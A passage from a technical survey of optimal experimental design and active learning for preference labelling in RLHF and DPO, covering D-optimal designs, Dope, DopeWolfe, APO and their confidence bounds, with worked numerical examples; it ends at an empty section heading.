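*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) extends the theorem to questions with K answers each, where a labeller responds to the whole list at once. The paper represents list i by a matrix Aᵢ. For rankings, the columns of Aᵢ are the K(K − 1)/2 feature differences between pairs of answers. The design matrix becomes V(π) = Σ π(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ, and a list's leverage is the sum of the leverages of its columns. The same proof shows that the D-optimal design reduces the largest list leverage to d/n.

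Their algorithm, Dope, finds π with a convex solver, draws n lists at random in those proportions, collects the feedback, fits θ and sorts each list by fitted reward. They analyse absolute and ranking feedback. With absolute feedback, the labeller gives every answer a noisy numerical score, the columns of Aᵢ are the answers' feature vectors, and least squares gives θ̂. With ranking feedback, the labeller orders the answers according to the Plackett-Luce model, and θ̂ is the constrained MLE that Zhu and colleagues analysed. In the bounds below, n is the number of lists drawn, Δ is the true reward gap between two answers, the sums run over all pairs in all lists, and C stands for unspecified constants.

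| | Numerical scores | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error summed over a list, worst list | d(16d + 8 ln(1/δ))/n | C K⁶(d² + d ln(1/δ))/n |
| Expected number of pairs in the wrong order | 2 Σ exp(−Δ²n/(8d)) | Σ exp(−Δ²n/(C K⁴d) + d) |

The squared-error bounds are of order d²/n in d and n, because they multiply the leverage, d/n, by a bound on the weighted parameter error that is proportional to d. Uniform sampling does not guarantee this rate. If only one of L lists carries information about some feature, the same argument gives a bound of order dL/n under uniform sampling, and L can be far larger than d. The factor K⁶ is the product of a K⁴ from Zhu and colleagues' proof, which may be loose, and a K² for the number of pairs in a list.

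For scores, two answers are misordered only if at least one of their estimates is off by Δ/2 or more, and the chance of that falls exponentially as n grows. (The conference version of Mukherjee and colleagues' paper prints 4d, but the proof gives 8d.) With 36 features, this bound puts the chance of misordering a pair below 5% after about 4,200 lists if the gap is 0.5, or about 106,000 if it is 0.1. For rankings, the extra d in the exponent keeps each term of the bound above 1, and therefore uninformative, until n exceeds C K⁴d²/Δ². Mukherjee and colleagues say their designs may not be optimal for ordering, where comparisons with small gaps matter most.

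With the explicit constant from Chen and colleagues, we can calculate the ranking guarantee for pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that features and parameters have length at most 1, so logits stay within 2 of zero and γ = 0.105. With 36 features and δ = 0.05, the D-optimal design guarantees a logit error of at most 466/√n for every comparison in the pool. This bound is vacuous below about 14,000 labels and falls to 0.4 at about 1.4 million.

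The theorems also assume that every nπ(i) is a whole number. There is always an optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct lists, however large the pool, so rounding up adds at most that many labels. The limit is 666 labels for d = 36 features and about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Dope draws the lists at random, but the proofs assume that each list i is drawn exactly nπ(i) times.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with uniform sampling, designs that average or cluster the answers' features, and the greedy active method of Das et al. The table shows how many lists the best of these alternatives needed to reach its lowest ranking loss, and how many Dope needed to reach the same loss. The results are averaged over 100 runs with ranking feedback.

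| Questions | Answers per question | Features | Best rival | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 synthetic | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| 2,000 from Nectar | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| 2,000 from Anthropic's dataset | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Dope needed between 30% and 60% as many lists as its best rival, at sample sizes far below those at which the theorems become informative. But the conditions were favourable, because the preference model was well specified by construction: Nectar and Anthropic's dataset supplied real questions and answers, but a Plackett-Luce model fitted to each dataset generated the labels. Random projections also reduced the text embeddings from 768 dimensions to 10 or 6 before the features were built. The experiments therefore don't show how many lists a design saves with human labels and thousands of features.

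### A guarantee on the chosen answer, and a limit

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, instead bound the policy error on the worst prompt, which they call simple regret. The loss on any prompt is at most the parameter error in the design's norm times the square root of the largest leverage, which the D-optimal design controls. With features and θ⋆ of length at most 1 and at least d² labels, the expected loss is at most roughly

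30 (d/√n) √ln(4n/d).

They also prove that for d of at least 16 there are problems in which every method loses at least e⁻⁵d/(4√n). They call the design optimal because the two bounds agree up to constants and a logarithm. The proof of the lower bound limits how much information n labels can carry, however the algorithm picks the pairs, so even adaptive selection cannot improve the worst-case rate.

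The upper and lower bounds match only in their rate. With 4,096 features, the upper bound falls below 2, the largest possible loss, at about 68 billion labels. At that point the lower bound is 0.000026, about 75,000 times smaller. A method could therefore improve greatly on the upper bound without contradicting the lower bound.

The analyst must also have the whole pool from the start. Scheid and colleagues consider a version in which prompts arrive one at a time and the algorithm must pick a pair of answers to the current prompt. An adversary who chooses the prompts can leave out the comparisons that a later decision will depend on. Even with two features, every algorithm's simple regret then stays above a positive constant for every n.

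### Computing a design over trillions of lists

The optimisation becomes hard when labellers can be asked to rank any K of N answers. With N = 100 and K = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible subsets, too many to list. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a randomised version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for constrained optimisation.

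Ordinary Frank-Wolfe finds the subset with the highest leverage under the current design, uses a line search to choose how much weight to shift onto it, and repeats. Each step adds at most one new subset, so the design stays sparse. The randomised version, DopeWolfe, searches only R subsets drawn at random. A subset's leverage is the sum of the leverages of its pairs, so the algorithm computes the pair leverages once per step (4,950 for 100 answers) and adds up those in each subset. It also updates the inverse of V directly instead of inverting a d-by-d matrix at every step.

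Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that DopeWolfe comes within ε of the best ln det V after a number of steps proportional to M/(Rε), where M is the number of subsets and R is the number drawn at random in each step. With 17 trillion subsets and R = 100,000, this is 170 million times as many steps as exact Frank-Wolfe needs. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the draw includes the best subset. In practice other subsets help too, and they report that about 100 steps usually suffice. For 161,700 subsets, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

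In simulations with 100 features, DopeWolfe's designs gave a lower ranking loss than uniform sampling or clustering. On two search datasets with complete rankings of 100 answers per question, they also beat uniform sampling at every list length tested. The feedback from these datasets was noiseless, so the test shows that the chosen subsets were informative but not how well the method works when labellers are inconsistent.

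### When the best design depends on the unknown parameter

The best design depends only on the features in linear regression, but in a logistic model it also depends on θ⋆, the parameter being estimated, because each comparison's information is scaled by σ′(zᵀθ⋆). The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem still holds if every z is multiplied by √σ′, but it then bounds σ′ · zᵀH⁻¹z by d/n. The variance of a logit can therefore be as large as d/(nσ′), so a lopsided comparison, where σ′ is small, may still have a large logit error even under the true D-optimal design. Its predicted probability is still precise, with a large-sample variance of at most d/(4n).

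Mukherjee and colleagues replace every σ′ with the same lower bound, which then drops out of the optimisation. The resulting design can be inefficient when logits are large. In the one-parameter model with θ⋆ = 1, suppose the pool offers z = 1, z = 2.4 and z = 5. A design that ignores curvature puts every label on z = 5, the longest comparison but also the least informative (0.17 per label, against 0.44 at z = 2.4). It therefore needs 2.6 times as many labels as the best design. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that logits stay within 2 of zero, which rules out this reversal because, among comparisons in the same direction, information increases with length until the logit reaches 2.4. Under their assumption σ′ varies by a factor of at most 2.4, compared with 38 if logits may reach 5.

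*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar simplification in learning one user's taste in images. Its method trains K policies that assemble image prompts, and the user picks a favourite among the K results. It optimises how often each policy visits each state instead of searching over whole prompts, which makes the design problem convex. It also replaces the unknown choice probabilities with 1/K. With two options and a Gaussian prior on θ centred at zero, the average probability is indeed 1/2. But the information depends on p(1 − p), whose average falls as z gets longer, so the substitution ignores curvature.

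They tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini in place of a user, choosing among four images to match each of ten styles. At the strongest regularisation they plotted, the fitted model predicted about 60% of held-out choices, against 25% for guessing. It kept this accuracy with fewer training episodes, while accuracy with random queries fell.

Another option is to estimate θ⋆ from a pilot sample and use the estimate to compute the design. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on synthetic pairs with 36 features and 500 labels in total, and also computed the ideal design from the true θ⋆.

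| Design | Largest prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore curvature (Dope) | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Plug in an estimate from 100 labels | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| Plug in an estimate from 200 labels | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| Plug in an estimate from 300 labels | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Plug in an estimate from 400 labels | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Use the true parameter | 9.2 | 0.092 |

Knowing θ⋆ would cut the prediction error by 42% and the ranking loss by 14%, so ignoring curvature does hurt the results here, but using a poor estimate of θ⋆ hurts them more. With 100 labels for 36 features, the pilot fit probably exaggerates many logits, and the design then leaves out comparisons whose outcomes only appear near-certain. Pilots of 300 or 400 labels gave slightly lower ranking losses than Dope but larger prediction errors. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the added complexity isn't worthwhile, although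 their evidence is a single simulated problem.

The analyst can also work in batches, designing one batch of comparisons, collecting its labels, and refitting θ before designing the next. This way, one bad early estimate doesn't determine all the later comparisons. Schacht and colleagues describe a variant that starts with choice probabilities of 1/K and later replaces them with estimates. Scheid and colleagues suggest batches as a practical compromise, since labellers rarely answer fast enough for an algorithm to update after every label. A batch of one label is the fully adaptive case, in which the algorithm picks each comparison using the latest estimate.

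Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for batches when labellers compare trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a policy produces. Their algorithm can obtain trajectories only by running policies. It gathers unlabelled pairs until the determinant of the design matrix has grown by a factor of 1 + c, where the user sets c. It then greedily picks the most informative pairs, with repeats allowed, and stops early if the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given. Labellers can compare the selected pairs in parallel. With 36 features, trajectory feature differences of length at most 1, light regularisation and c = 1, 10,000 rounds need at most about 290 batches.

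The total reward lost over T rounds grows at most as √((1 + c)d³T/γ), up to logarithms, so waiting to update increases the bound by only a constant factor. The number of labels required by the underlying confidence bound grows as 1/γ, compared with 1/γ² in the lemma of Zhu and colleagues. If logits may reach 5, that removes a factor of about 150, though logarithms and constants offset part of the gain. Earlier labels affect which trajectories the policies generate, but the selection step still ignores curvature, so those labels don't change the weight the design gives to a lopsided comparison.

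Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on balancing a simulated pole on a cart, using synthetic preferences. The version with optimal design reached the highest reward of the three they compared and used far fewer labels. No theorem guarantees this reduction, because in the worst case any method with regret of order √T needs a number of labels proportional to T.

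## Choosing each comparison from earlier answers

Earlier labels can improve the choice of later comparisons by showing which comparisons are close, and so informative, and by ruling out answers that need no further attention. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, measured the saving by fitting a logistic model with 25 features to people's judgements about shoes and drawing new labels from it. They counted how many labels an algorithm needs to identify the most "open" of 3,327 shoes with a guaranteed probability. A design computed once, after a pilot sample, needed 269 million labels. An algorithm that drops losing shoes after each round and then computes a new design needed 92 million. Both counts are huge because the reward gap at the top was only about 0.0001. For the most comfortable shoe, the counts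 were 8.5 million and 4.6 million. On two other attributes, the pilot sample was enough to identify the winning shoe, so the methods tied.

The adaptive algorithm fits each estimate only to the latest round's labels. It discards earlier labels, even though this wastes data, because the error bound for a fixed dataset does not hold when those labels influence which comparisons the dataset contains.

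### How adaptive selection breaks the proof

Suppose two answers are evenly matched, and an algorithm asks one labeller to choose between them. If the first answer wins, the algorithm moves on to other comparisons. If it loses, the algorithm asks a second labeller. The first answer's expected share of wins is 62.5%, even though every label is a fair coin toss. Once we know that the algorithm asked twice, the first label is no longer random, because it must have been a loss.

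Only one step of the fixed-dataset proof fails under adaptive selection. The curvature argument still works because it holds for any set of comparisons. The step that fails is the bound of d/(4n) on the expected value of gᵀS⁻¹g, which is derived by averaging over the noise in g with S held constant. Under adaptive selection, S depends on that same noise.

This mistake is easy to make. Jun and colleagues found it in an algorithm that Li, Lu and Zhou published in 2017. The algorithm sorts labels into groups so that no label influences which comparisons join its own group, but all the groups share the labels from an initial random phase. One group's estimate can therefore decide which comparisons reach a second group, which then combines them with the very labels that helped to select them. Jun and colleagues fix this by giving each group its own initial labels, at the cost that no estimate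 uses all the data. (Zhao and Jun restore a fixed design with an extra sampling stage instead.)

### A noise bound for any selection rule

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, found a repair that keeps every label. Let eᵢ be the noise in label i, as in the fixed-dataset proof. Given everything observed so far, including the comparison just chosen, eᵢ still has mean zero. A running sum of such terms is called a martingale. Let V = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ, now a sum over labels and not an average, and let L be the greatest length of any z. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every n simultaneously,

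‖Σ eᵢzᵢ‖²_(V⁻¹) ≤ ¼ ( ln(det V / λᵈ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) ≤ ¼ ( d ln(1 + nL²/(λd)) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Mathematicians call this a self-normalized bound, because the matrix that scales the noise is built from the same chosen comparisons.

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. Fix a direction v and define a fortune

M(v) = exp( Σ eᵢ vᵀzᵢ − ⅛ Σ (vᵀzᵢ)² ).

M(v) starts at 1, and each label multiplies it by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1, because the noise in a binary label lies in an interval of length one. This holds for any rule that chooses z from earlier answers. The probability that M(v) ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. Averaging M(v) over a Gaussian distribution of v gives a quantity with the same property, and the Gaussian integral has a closed form that contains the determinant of V. With probability at least 1 − δ, this average always stays below 1/δ,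 and taking logarithms of that inequality gives the bound.

Adaptive selection replaces the leading term d in the fixed-dataset bound with d ln(1 + nL²/(λd)). With 4,096 features, 700,000 labels and λ = L = 1, this makes the bound about five times as large. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that no proof can remove the logarithm entirely, because an algorithm can keep collecting labels until the noise happens to look extreme, and a guarantee that holds for every n has to cover that stopping point.

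### Using the curvature of each comparison

On its own, this repair leaves the price of large logits unchanged. It keeps the worst-case assumptions about label noise and curvature. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, relax both. (A bandit problem is one in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and learns from the result.)

They prove a martingale bound on the noise that uses each label's true variance, σ′(zᵀθ⋆). This variance is also the comparison's Fisher information, so the information matrix H can replace V. With λ of order d ln n, the noise measured with H is of order √(d ln n), with no dependence on γ.

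The proof controls the curvature using self-concordance, |σ″| ≤ σ′, which implies that moving a logit by one unit changes σ′ by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. The curvature at the estimate is therefore close to the curvature at the true parameter once the two predict similar logits, and the proof no longer has to assume the worst-case curvature everywhere. The resulting confidence set is narrow in directions where both labels were about equally likely and wide where one label was nearly certain.

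Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, supply a version with every constant given. Their set contains each permitted θ whose summed log loss exceeds that of θ̂ by at most

β² = ln(1/δ) + d ln(2eBK/d), with K = (1 + B/2)n.

This form assumes that z has length at most 1, θ has length at most B, and 2BK is at least d. The proof again starts with a fortune, here the likelihood of the labels under θ divided by their likelihood under θ⋆, and averages it uniformly over all permitted parameters. A copy of the permitted set, scaled toward θ̂ by a factor c ≤ 1, has a fraction cᵈ of the original volume, and inside it the log loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2BKc. Choosing the best c gives β². Earlier sets of this kind had an extra factor of B in the radius.

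In the one-parameter example with B = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,900 labels, an estimate of 1 gives a set that extends down to about 0.74. That error of 0.26 is close to the 0.27 from Zhao and Jun's fixed-design interval, so with one parameter, allowing comparisons to be chosen adaptively barely weakens the guarantee.

Lee and colleagues also relax the set to an ellipsoid that is easier to compute with, ‖θ⋆ − θ̂‖²_H ≤ 2(1 + B)β², where H is evaluated at θ̂. The label counts in the table come from this ellipsoid. They guarantee a root-mean-square logit error of at most 0.4 over the labelled comparisons, with 4,096 features and δ = 0.05, even if every comparison has the smallest possible curvature.

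| Largest logit | Fixed dataset, formula of Chen and colleagues | Any selection rule, ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | 4.8 million |
| 5 | 610 million | 770 million |
| 7 | 33 billion | 8.9 billion |

The number of labels needed under the ellipsoid grows as 1/γ instead of 1/γ², times a factor that grows slowly with B. The ellipsoid therefore requires fewer labels at large logits, even though it also permits adaptive selection. If some comparisons are close, H is larger and the ellipsoid shrinks further, while the fixed-dataset formula stays the same.

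### What adaptivity costs on a single comparison

The guarantee for a single comparison is where adaptive selection is expensive. Jun and colleagues derived the original form of the interval that Zhao and Jun use. For a fixed design with m distinct comparisons, and one further comparison z fixed in advance,

|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ⋆)| ≤ 3.5 × √leverage × √ln(2(2 + m)/δ),

provided that no labelled comparison has a leverage above 1/(d + ln(6(2 + m)/δ)). In the one-parameter example this holds from 35 labels onwards, much earlier than Zhao and Jun's version, but the larger constant raises the error at 1,900 labels to 0.40.

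If the noise in the answers did not influence the choice of comparisons, it has no tendency to align with z, so the multiplier on √leverage does not grow with d. Under adaptive selection the noise might align with z, so the proofs bound the error in every direction at once, which introduces a factor of about √d.

| Guarantee | Valid under adaptive selection | Multiplier on √leverage | Where curvature enters |
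|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | No | √ln(m/δ) | Leverage, and a minimum sample size of order d²/γ |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, with worst-case curvature | Yes | √(d ln n) | Division by γ, with leverage computed from V |
| Faury and colleagues | Yes | B^(3/2) √(d + ln(n/δ)) | Leverage |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | √(B(d ln(Bn/d) + ln(1/δ))) | Leverage |

With 4,096 features, logits of at most 1 and a D-optimal design, the fixed-design interval of Jun and colleagues is certain to apply from about 86 million labels. At that sample size, it guarantees an error of at most 0.24 on any one comparison, while the ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues gives a vacuous bound of 6.9 for the same leverage. The minimum sample size is the fixed-design interval's main weakness, but the interval still improves on that of Li, Lu and Zhou, whose required sample size grows as d³/γ⁴ under the same kind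 of design.

Some dependence on curvature is unavoidable under any selection rule. Jun and colleagues construct problems with a very long list of comparisons. In one of them the first answer nearly always wins, and in all the others it nearly always loses. A label on one of the others gives almost no information about which comparison is the exception, so an algorithm has to search the list. With 400 features, the list can have e²⁵ entries, and finding the exception then takes more than 4 billion labels on average, even though θ has only 400 entries. Every logit in this example is at least 25 in absolute value, so it shows what can happen in extreme cases and is not a model of human preferences.

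### Why the largest uncertainty must fall

A confidence set is useful only if the leverages shrink. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem guarantees this under a D-optimal design, but an adaptive algorithm needs a different argument. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the argument they use to work by Lai and others from around 1980.

Let Vᵢ be the matrix just before label i, and let uᵢ = zᵢᵀVᵢ⁻¹zᵢ be the leverage of the chosen comparison, ignoring curvature. Adding zᵢzᵢᵀ multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + uᵢ. After n labels, therefore,

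Σ ln(1 + uᵢ) = ln(det V / λᵈ) ≤ d ln(1 + nL²/(λd)).

The inequality holds because each label adds at most L² to the sum of V's eigenvalues, and the determinant is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. If λ is at least L², every uᵢ is at most 1, so uᵢ ≤ 2 ln(1 + uᵢ) and

Σ uᵢ ≤ 2d ln(1 + nL²/(λd)).

The leverages along any sequence of comparisons thus add up to at most order d ln n. An algorithm could still leave some comparison poorly covered by never choosing it. To prevent this, it can always label the comparison with the largest leverage in the pool. Since V only grows, the largest leverage never rises, so the last comparison chosen has leverage no larger than the average, which is at most 2d ln(1 + nL²/(λd))/n. The same bound holds for every other comparison in the pool.

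In the earlier pool, 99% of comparisons lie along one feature and 1% along another. The greedy rule alternates between the two, as a D-optimal design would, and it does equally well. With λ = 1, both leverages are 0.002 after 1,000 labels, while the bound is 0.025. In this example, the logarithm in the bound comes from the proof.

The error on any comparison is at most the radius of the confidence set times the square root of the comparison's leverage. The radius is of order √(d ln n) and the square root of the leverage is of order √(d ln n / n), so the error is at most of order d ln n/√n. One factor of √d arises because the bound must hold in every direction even when comparisons are chosen adaptively, and the other because the n labels are spread over d directions.

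### Active Preference Optimization

Das et al. turn this argument into an algorithm for RLHF called Active Preference Optimization (APO). In each round, APO fits θ̂ to all the labels so far and computes H at that estimate. It then searches every prompt and every pair of answers for the comparison with the largest leverage zᵀH⁻¹z, and sends it to a labeller. After n rounds, it averages the n estimates and picks, for each prompt, the answer with the highest reward under that average.

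Averaging the estimates over rounds simplifies the proof. For any prompt, let z be the feature difference between the best answer and the one APO picks. The averaged estimate ranks APO's pick at least as high as the best answer, so the true loss zᵀθ⋆ is at most the average over rounds of zᵀ(θ⋆ − θ̂ᵢ), where θ̂ᵢ is the estimate in round i. In each round, this error is at most the confidence radius times the square root of z's leverage. APO chose the comparison with the largest leverage, so z's leverage is no larger than that comparison's, and the sum-of-leverages argument bounds the total.

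One obstacle remains, which Lee and colleagues and Faury and colleagues also met. The determinant argument requires that each label adds one term to the matrix and leaves the others alone. When H is evaluated at the current estimate, every refit changes the weights of all the earlier labels. Das et al. avoid this by replacing H with its lower bound γV, at a cost of 1/√γ. With features of length at most 1 and θ⋆ of length at most B, their bound on the loss for the worst prompt is

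C B^(3/2) √( (d ln(Bn/d) + ln(n/δ)) × ln(1 + γn/(λd)) × d/(γn) ),

or d/√(γn) up to logarithms and the factor in B. (They write κ for 1/γ, so the rate appears in their paper as d√(κ/n).) C is an unspecified constant. Even if C were 1, the bound for B = 1 and 4,096 features would be vacuous below about 10 billion labels.

Das et al. state their version of the sum-of-leverages lemma without the condition λ ≥ L², and their choice of λ violates this condition when B = 1. This is easy to fix, because leverages above 1 can occur only in early rounds. Allowing for them roughly doubles the bound in this case and doesn't change the rate.

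The bound gives adaptive selection no advantage in d, n or γ over a fixed design. The largest leverage in a D-optimal design is at most d/(γn), and combining this with the confidence set of Lee and colleagues also gives d/√(γn). Using earlier labels to find close comparisons could in principle do better, but the step from H to γV removes that benefit from the bound.

### How much any algorithm could gain

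Like Scheid and colleagues, Das et al. prove a lower bound of order d/√n for every selection rule. The answers in their example are the corners of a d-dimensional cube with coordinates ±½, and each true weight is either 1/√n or −1/√n. The best answer matches the sign of every weight. Changing one sign alters the reward differences so little that n labels can't reliably detect it, even if every label goes to the most helpful pair. For some choice of signs, at least 15% of the coordinates are wrong in expectation. Each wrong coordinate costs 1/√n, so the expected loss is at least 0.15 d/√n. (The published constant is twice as large because the last step charges 2/√n per coordinate, although the answers differ there by only one unit.)

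The cube's feature vectors are longer than the upper bound allows when d exceeds 4. Shrinking them and enlarging the weights by the same factor leaves the problem unchanged, and the enlarged weights stay within B = 1 when n is at least d²/4. The upper and lower bounds then match in d and n, up to logarithmic factors.

The bounds may depend on γ differently. All the logits in the cube example are small at that sample size, so the example doesn't show how lopsided comparisons affect the error. Das et al. conjecture that the true lower bound is d/√(γn). Bandit algorithms such as those of Lee and colleagues remove γ from the leading term of their total loss, but that loss is in probabilities, which barely change when a large logit is wrong. Das et al. measure loss in rewards, where an error of 1 counts the same at every logit.

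### Which pair to compare

The closest earlier guarantee is from Mehta et al. (2023). According to Das et al., the method of Mehta et al. selects prompts by the uncertainty of the estimated rewards and picks one of the two answers actively, but draws the other at random. Its bound grows as 1/γ instead of 1/√γ. The bound also relies on the Borda score, the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn answer to the same prompt. Mehta et al. assume that this score belongs to the same function class as the reward, so if rewards are linear in the features, Borda scores must be too.

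That assumption generally fails under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a prompt has three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 5. Their Borda scores, averaging over all three answers, are 0.26, 0.42 and 0.83. The score rises by 0.16 per unit of reward between the first two answers and by 0.10 between the last two, so it is not linear in the reward. Giving every prompt-answer pair its own feature would satisfy the assumption, but 10,000 prompts with four answers each would then need 40,000 features. The Borda winner is still the right target in this model, because a higher reward always raises the chance of beating a random rival and the two scores therefore rank the answers identically. The error comes from estimating the Borda score with a linear function.

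Other adaptive rules can fail. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies optimistic algorithms, which favour answers that might be very good. One such algorithm draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. In the paper's example, it has three possible answers, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. If it happens to miss the good answer at first, both bad answers look promising because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain. The algorithm then compares the bad answers with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty.

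With probability at least 0.16, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best value of its training objective for up to ½e^(r/β) rounds. Here r is the largest reward the model allows and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near the original model. With r = 1 and β = 0.02, a typical setting for InstructGPT, that is more than 10²¹ rounds.

If the second answer always comes from the original model and that model's answers are poor, the new answer nearly always wins and the label carries little information. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. APO scores the feature difference of the pair, so it requests a label for two uncertain answers only if the gap between them is uncertain.

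### Does random sampling of prompts fail?

Das et al. argue for active selection with an example in which choosing prompts uniformly at random leaves a constant loss. There are N prompts with two answers each. The feature difference is (1, 0) on every prompt except one odd prompt, where it is (−½, √3/2). The true parameter is α(½, √3/2), so the better answer's reward is α/2 higher on every prompt. If random sampling misses the odd prompt and every label favours the better answer, the MLE constrained to length α is (α, 0). It ranks the answers correctly on every ordinary prompt but wrongly on the odd one, where the policy loses α/2.

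The preprint sets α = 2 ln(N − 1) to make unanimous labels likely. The failure then happens with probability at least 1 − 2n/N. With N = 10,000 prompts and n = 100 labels, this bound is 98%, and the loss is 9.2.

The example is limited in three ways. Random sampling fails because there are far fewer labels than prompts, so a developer who could afford to label every prompt would not have this problem. The loss counts only the worst prompt, and the average over all 10,000 prompts is about 0.0009. The reward scale also grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so labellers in the example agree 9,999 times in 10,000, while real preference labels are much noisier.

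APO's guarantee is vacuous on this problem. The permitted logits reach 18.4, so 1/γ is about 100 million and d/√(γn) is 2,000 at 100 labels. The algorithm itself would do well, because it selects the odd prompt no later than its second choice. But so would a D-optimal design, which puts half its labels on that prompt without using any answers. The example supports covering every direction, which does not require adaptive selection.

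### Experiments with GPT-2 and Gemma-2b

For language models, Das et al. use a simplified version of APO that chooses comparisons in batches and measures leverage with V instead of H. V depends only on the features, so with a fixed encoder, as in their pseudocode, the labels never influence which comparisons the algorithm chooses, and the method amounts to a greedy fixed design. The algorithm also does not update V within a batch, so a batch can contain many similar comparisons. The experiments therefore compare designed selection with random selection and do not measure the benefit of using earlier answers to choose comparisons.

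In one experiment, Das et al. fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, with 8,000 comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing. A reward model trained on the 5% of the data that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Das et al. then trained policies with reinforcement learning, using 10% of the data for APO and 40% for random sampling. They measured how often each policy's text beat that of the model before reinforcement learning.

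| Selection method | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| APO | 72% |
| Mehta and colleagues | 62% |
| Muldrew and colleagues, a heuristic based on the uncertainty of generated answers | 56% |
| Random | 54% |

The other experiment used Gemma-2b and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. It used a reward model based on Mistral-7B both as a stand-in for the true reward and to evaluate the results. APO's reward model was more accurate than random sampling's at every budget tested, up to 4,000 labels. APO's policy beat the starting model, which had no reinforcement learning, 55% of the time, while random sampling's policy beat it only 40% of the time. In the preprint's direct comparison, APO's policy beat random sampling's 60% of the time.

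Das et al. weighted the Gemma training pool toward close comparisons because they expected random sampling to do worse on such a mixture. Of about 17,300 available comparisons, 43% were close, with a reward gap between −1 and 1, and 19% were easy, with a gap above 3. In the pool of 8,000, they raised the share of close comparisons to 56% and cut the share of easy ones to 13%. The gain over random sampling could therefore be smaller on an unaltered dataset.

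## Active direct preference optimization

The guarantees above apply to reward models, whereas DPO trains the language model on the labels directly. Kveton and colleagues give what they describe as the first analysis of active selection for DPO. They propose two algorithms, ADPO and ADPO+, and state that with probability at least 1 − δ the largest logit error over a pool of comparisons is of order

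d √(ln(1/δ)/n),

up to other logarithms. (Ji et al. (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use the name ADPO for a different algorithm, which matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels.)

### DPO as logistic regression

DPO starts from the usual objective of RLHF: a high expected reward, minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, normally the model before preference training. The policy that maximises this objective is

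π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π/π₀) + β ln Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. DPO puts the policy in training in place of π and maximises the likelihood of the labels.

Kveton and colleagues assume a log-linear policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θᵀφ). The log-ratio of two answers' probabilities is then zᵀθ. Writing b for the same log-ratio under the reference policy, the logit of a preference is

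β(zᵀθ − b).

This is logistic regression with features βz and a known offset −βb, which the reference model supplies before anyone labels anything.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model is four times as likely to write the first answer as the second. If training raises that ratio to eight, the logit is 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07, which corresponds to a 52% preference for the first answer. To predict a 73% preference, the policy must multiply the reference model's ratio by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The theorem bounds |zᵀ(θ̂ − θ⋆)|, the error in the policy's log-ratio. The error in the log-odds of the preference is β times that, so the two errors are the same only at β = 1, the value used in the paper's main simulations.

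Let a be 1 if the labeller chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the summed loss is β Σ (σ(β(zᵢᵀθ − bᵢ)) − aᵢ) zᵢ. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

β² Σ σ′(β(zᵢᵀθ − bᵢ)) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The expression does not depend on the labels, so an algorithm with an estimate of θ can calculate how much information a comparison would add before requesting its label. While the policy equals the reference model, every logit is zero and every comparison has the same weight, β²/4. The weights start to differ as the policy moves away from the reference model.

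Log-linearity is a strong assumption. If the reference model is also log-linear, with parameter θ₀, the implied reward is βφᵀ(θ − θ₀), which is linear in the features, as in the earlier theorems. If it isn't, the model is well specified only if the true reward happens to contain the reference model's log-probabilities. Real language models are not log-linear in this sense. They multiply probabilities over tokens, each with its own normalising constant, so the log-ratio of two answers is not linear in a single last-layer vector. Kveton and colleagues use the log-linear form to select comparisons for real models as well. (Another method, *ActiveDPO*, drops the assumption of a linear reward.)

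### The ADPO and ADPO+ selection rules

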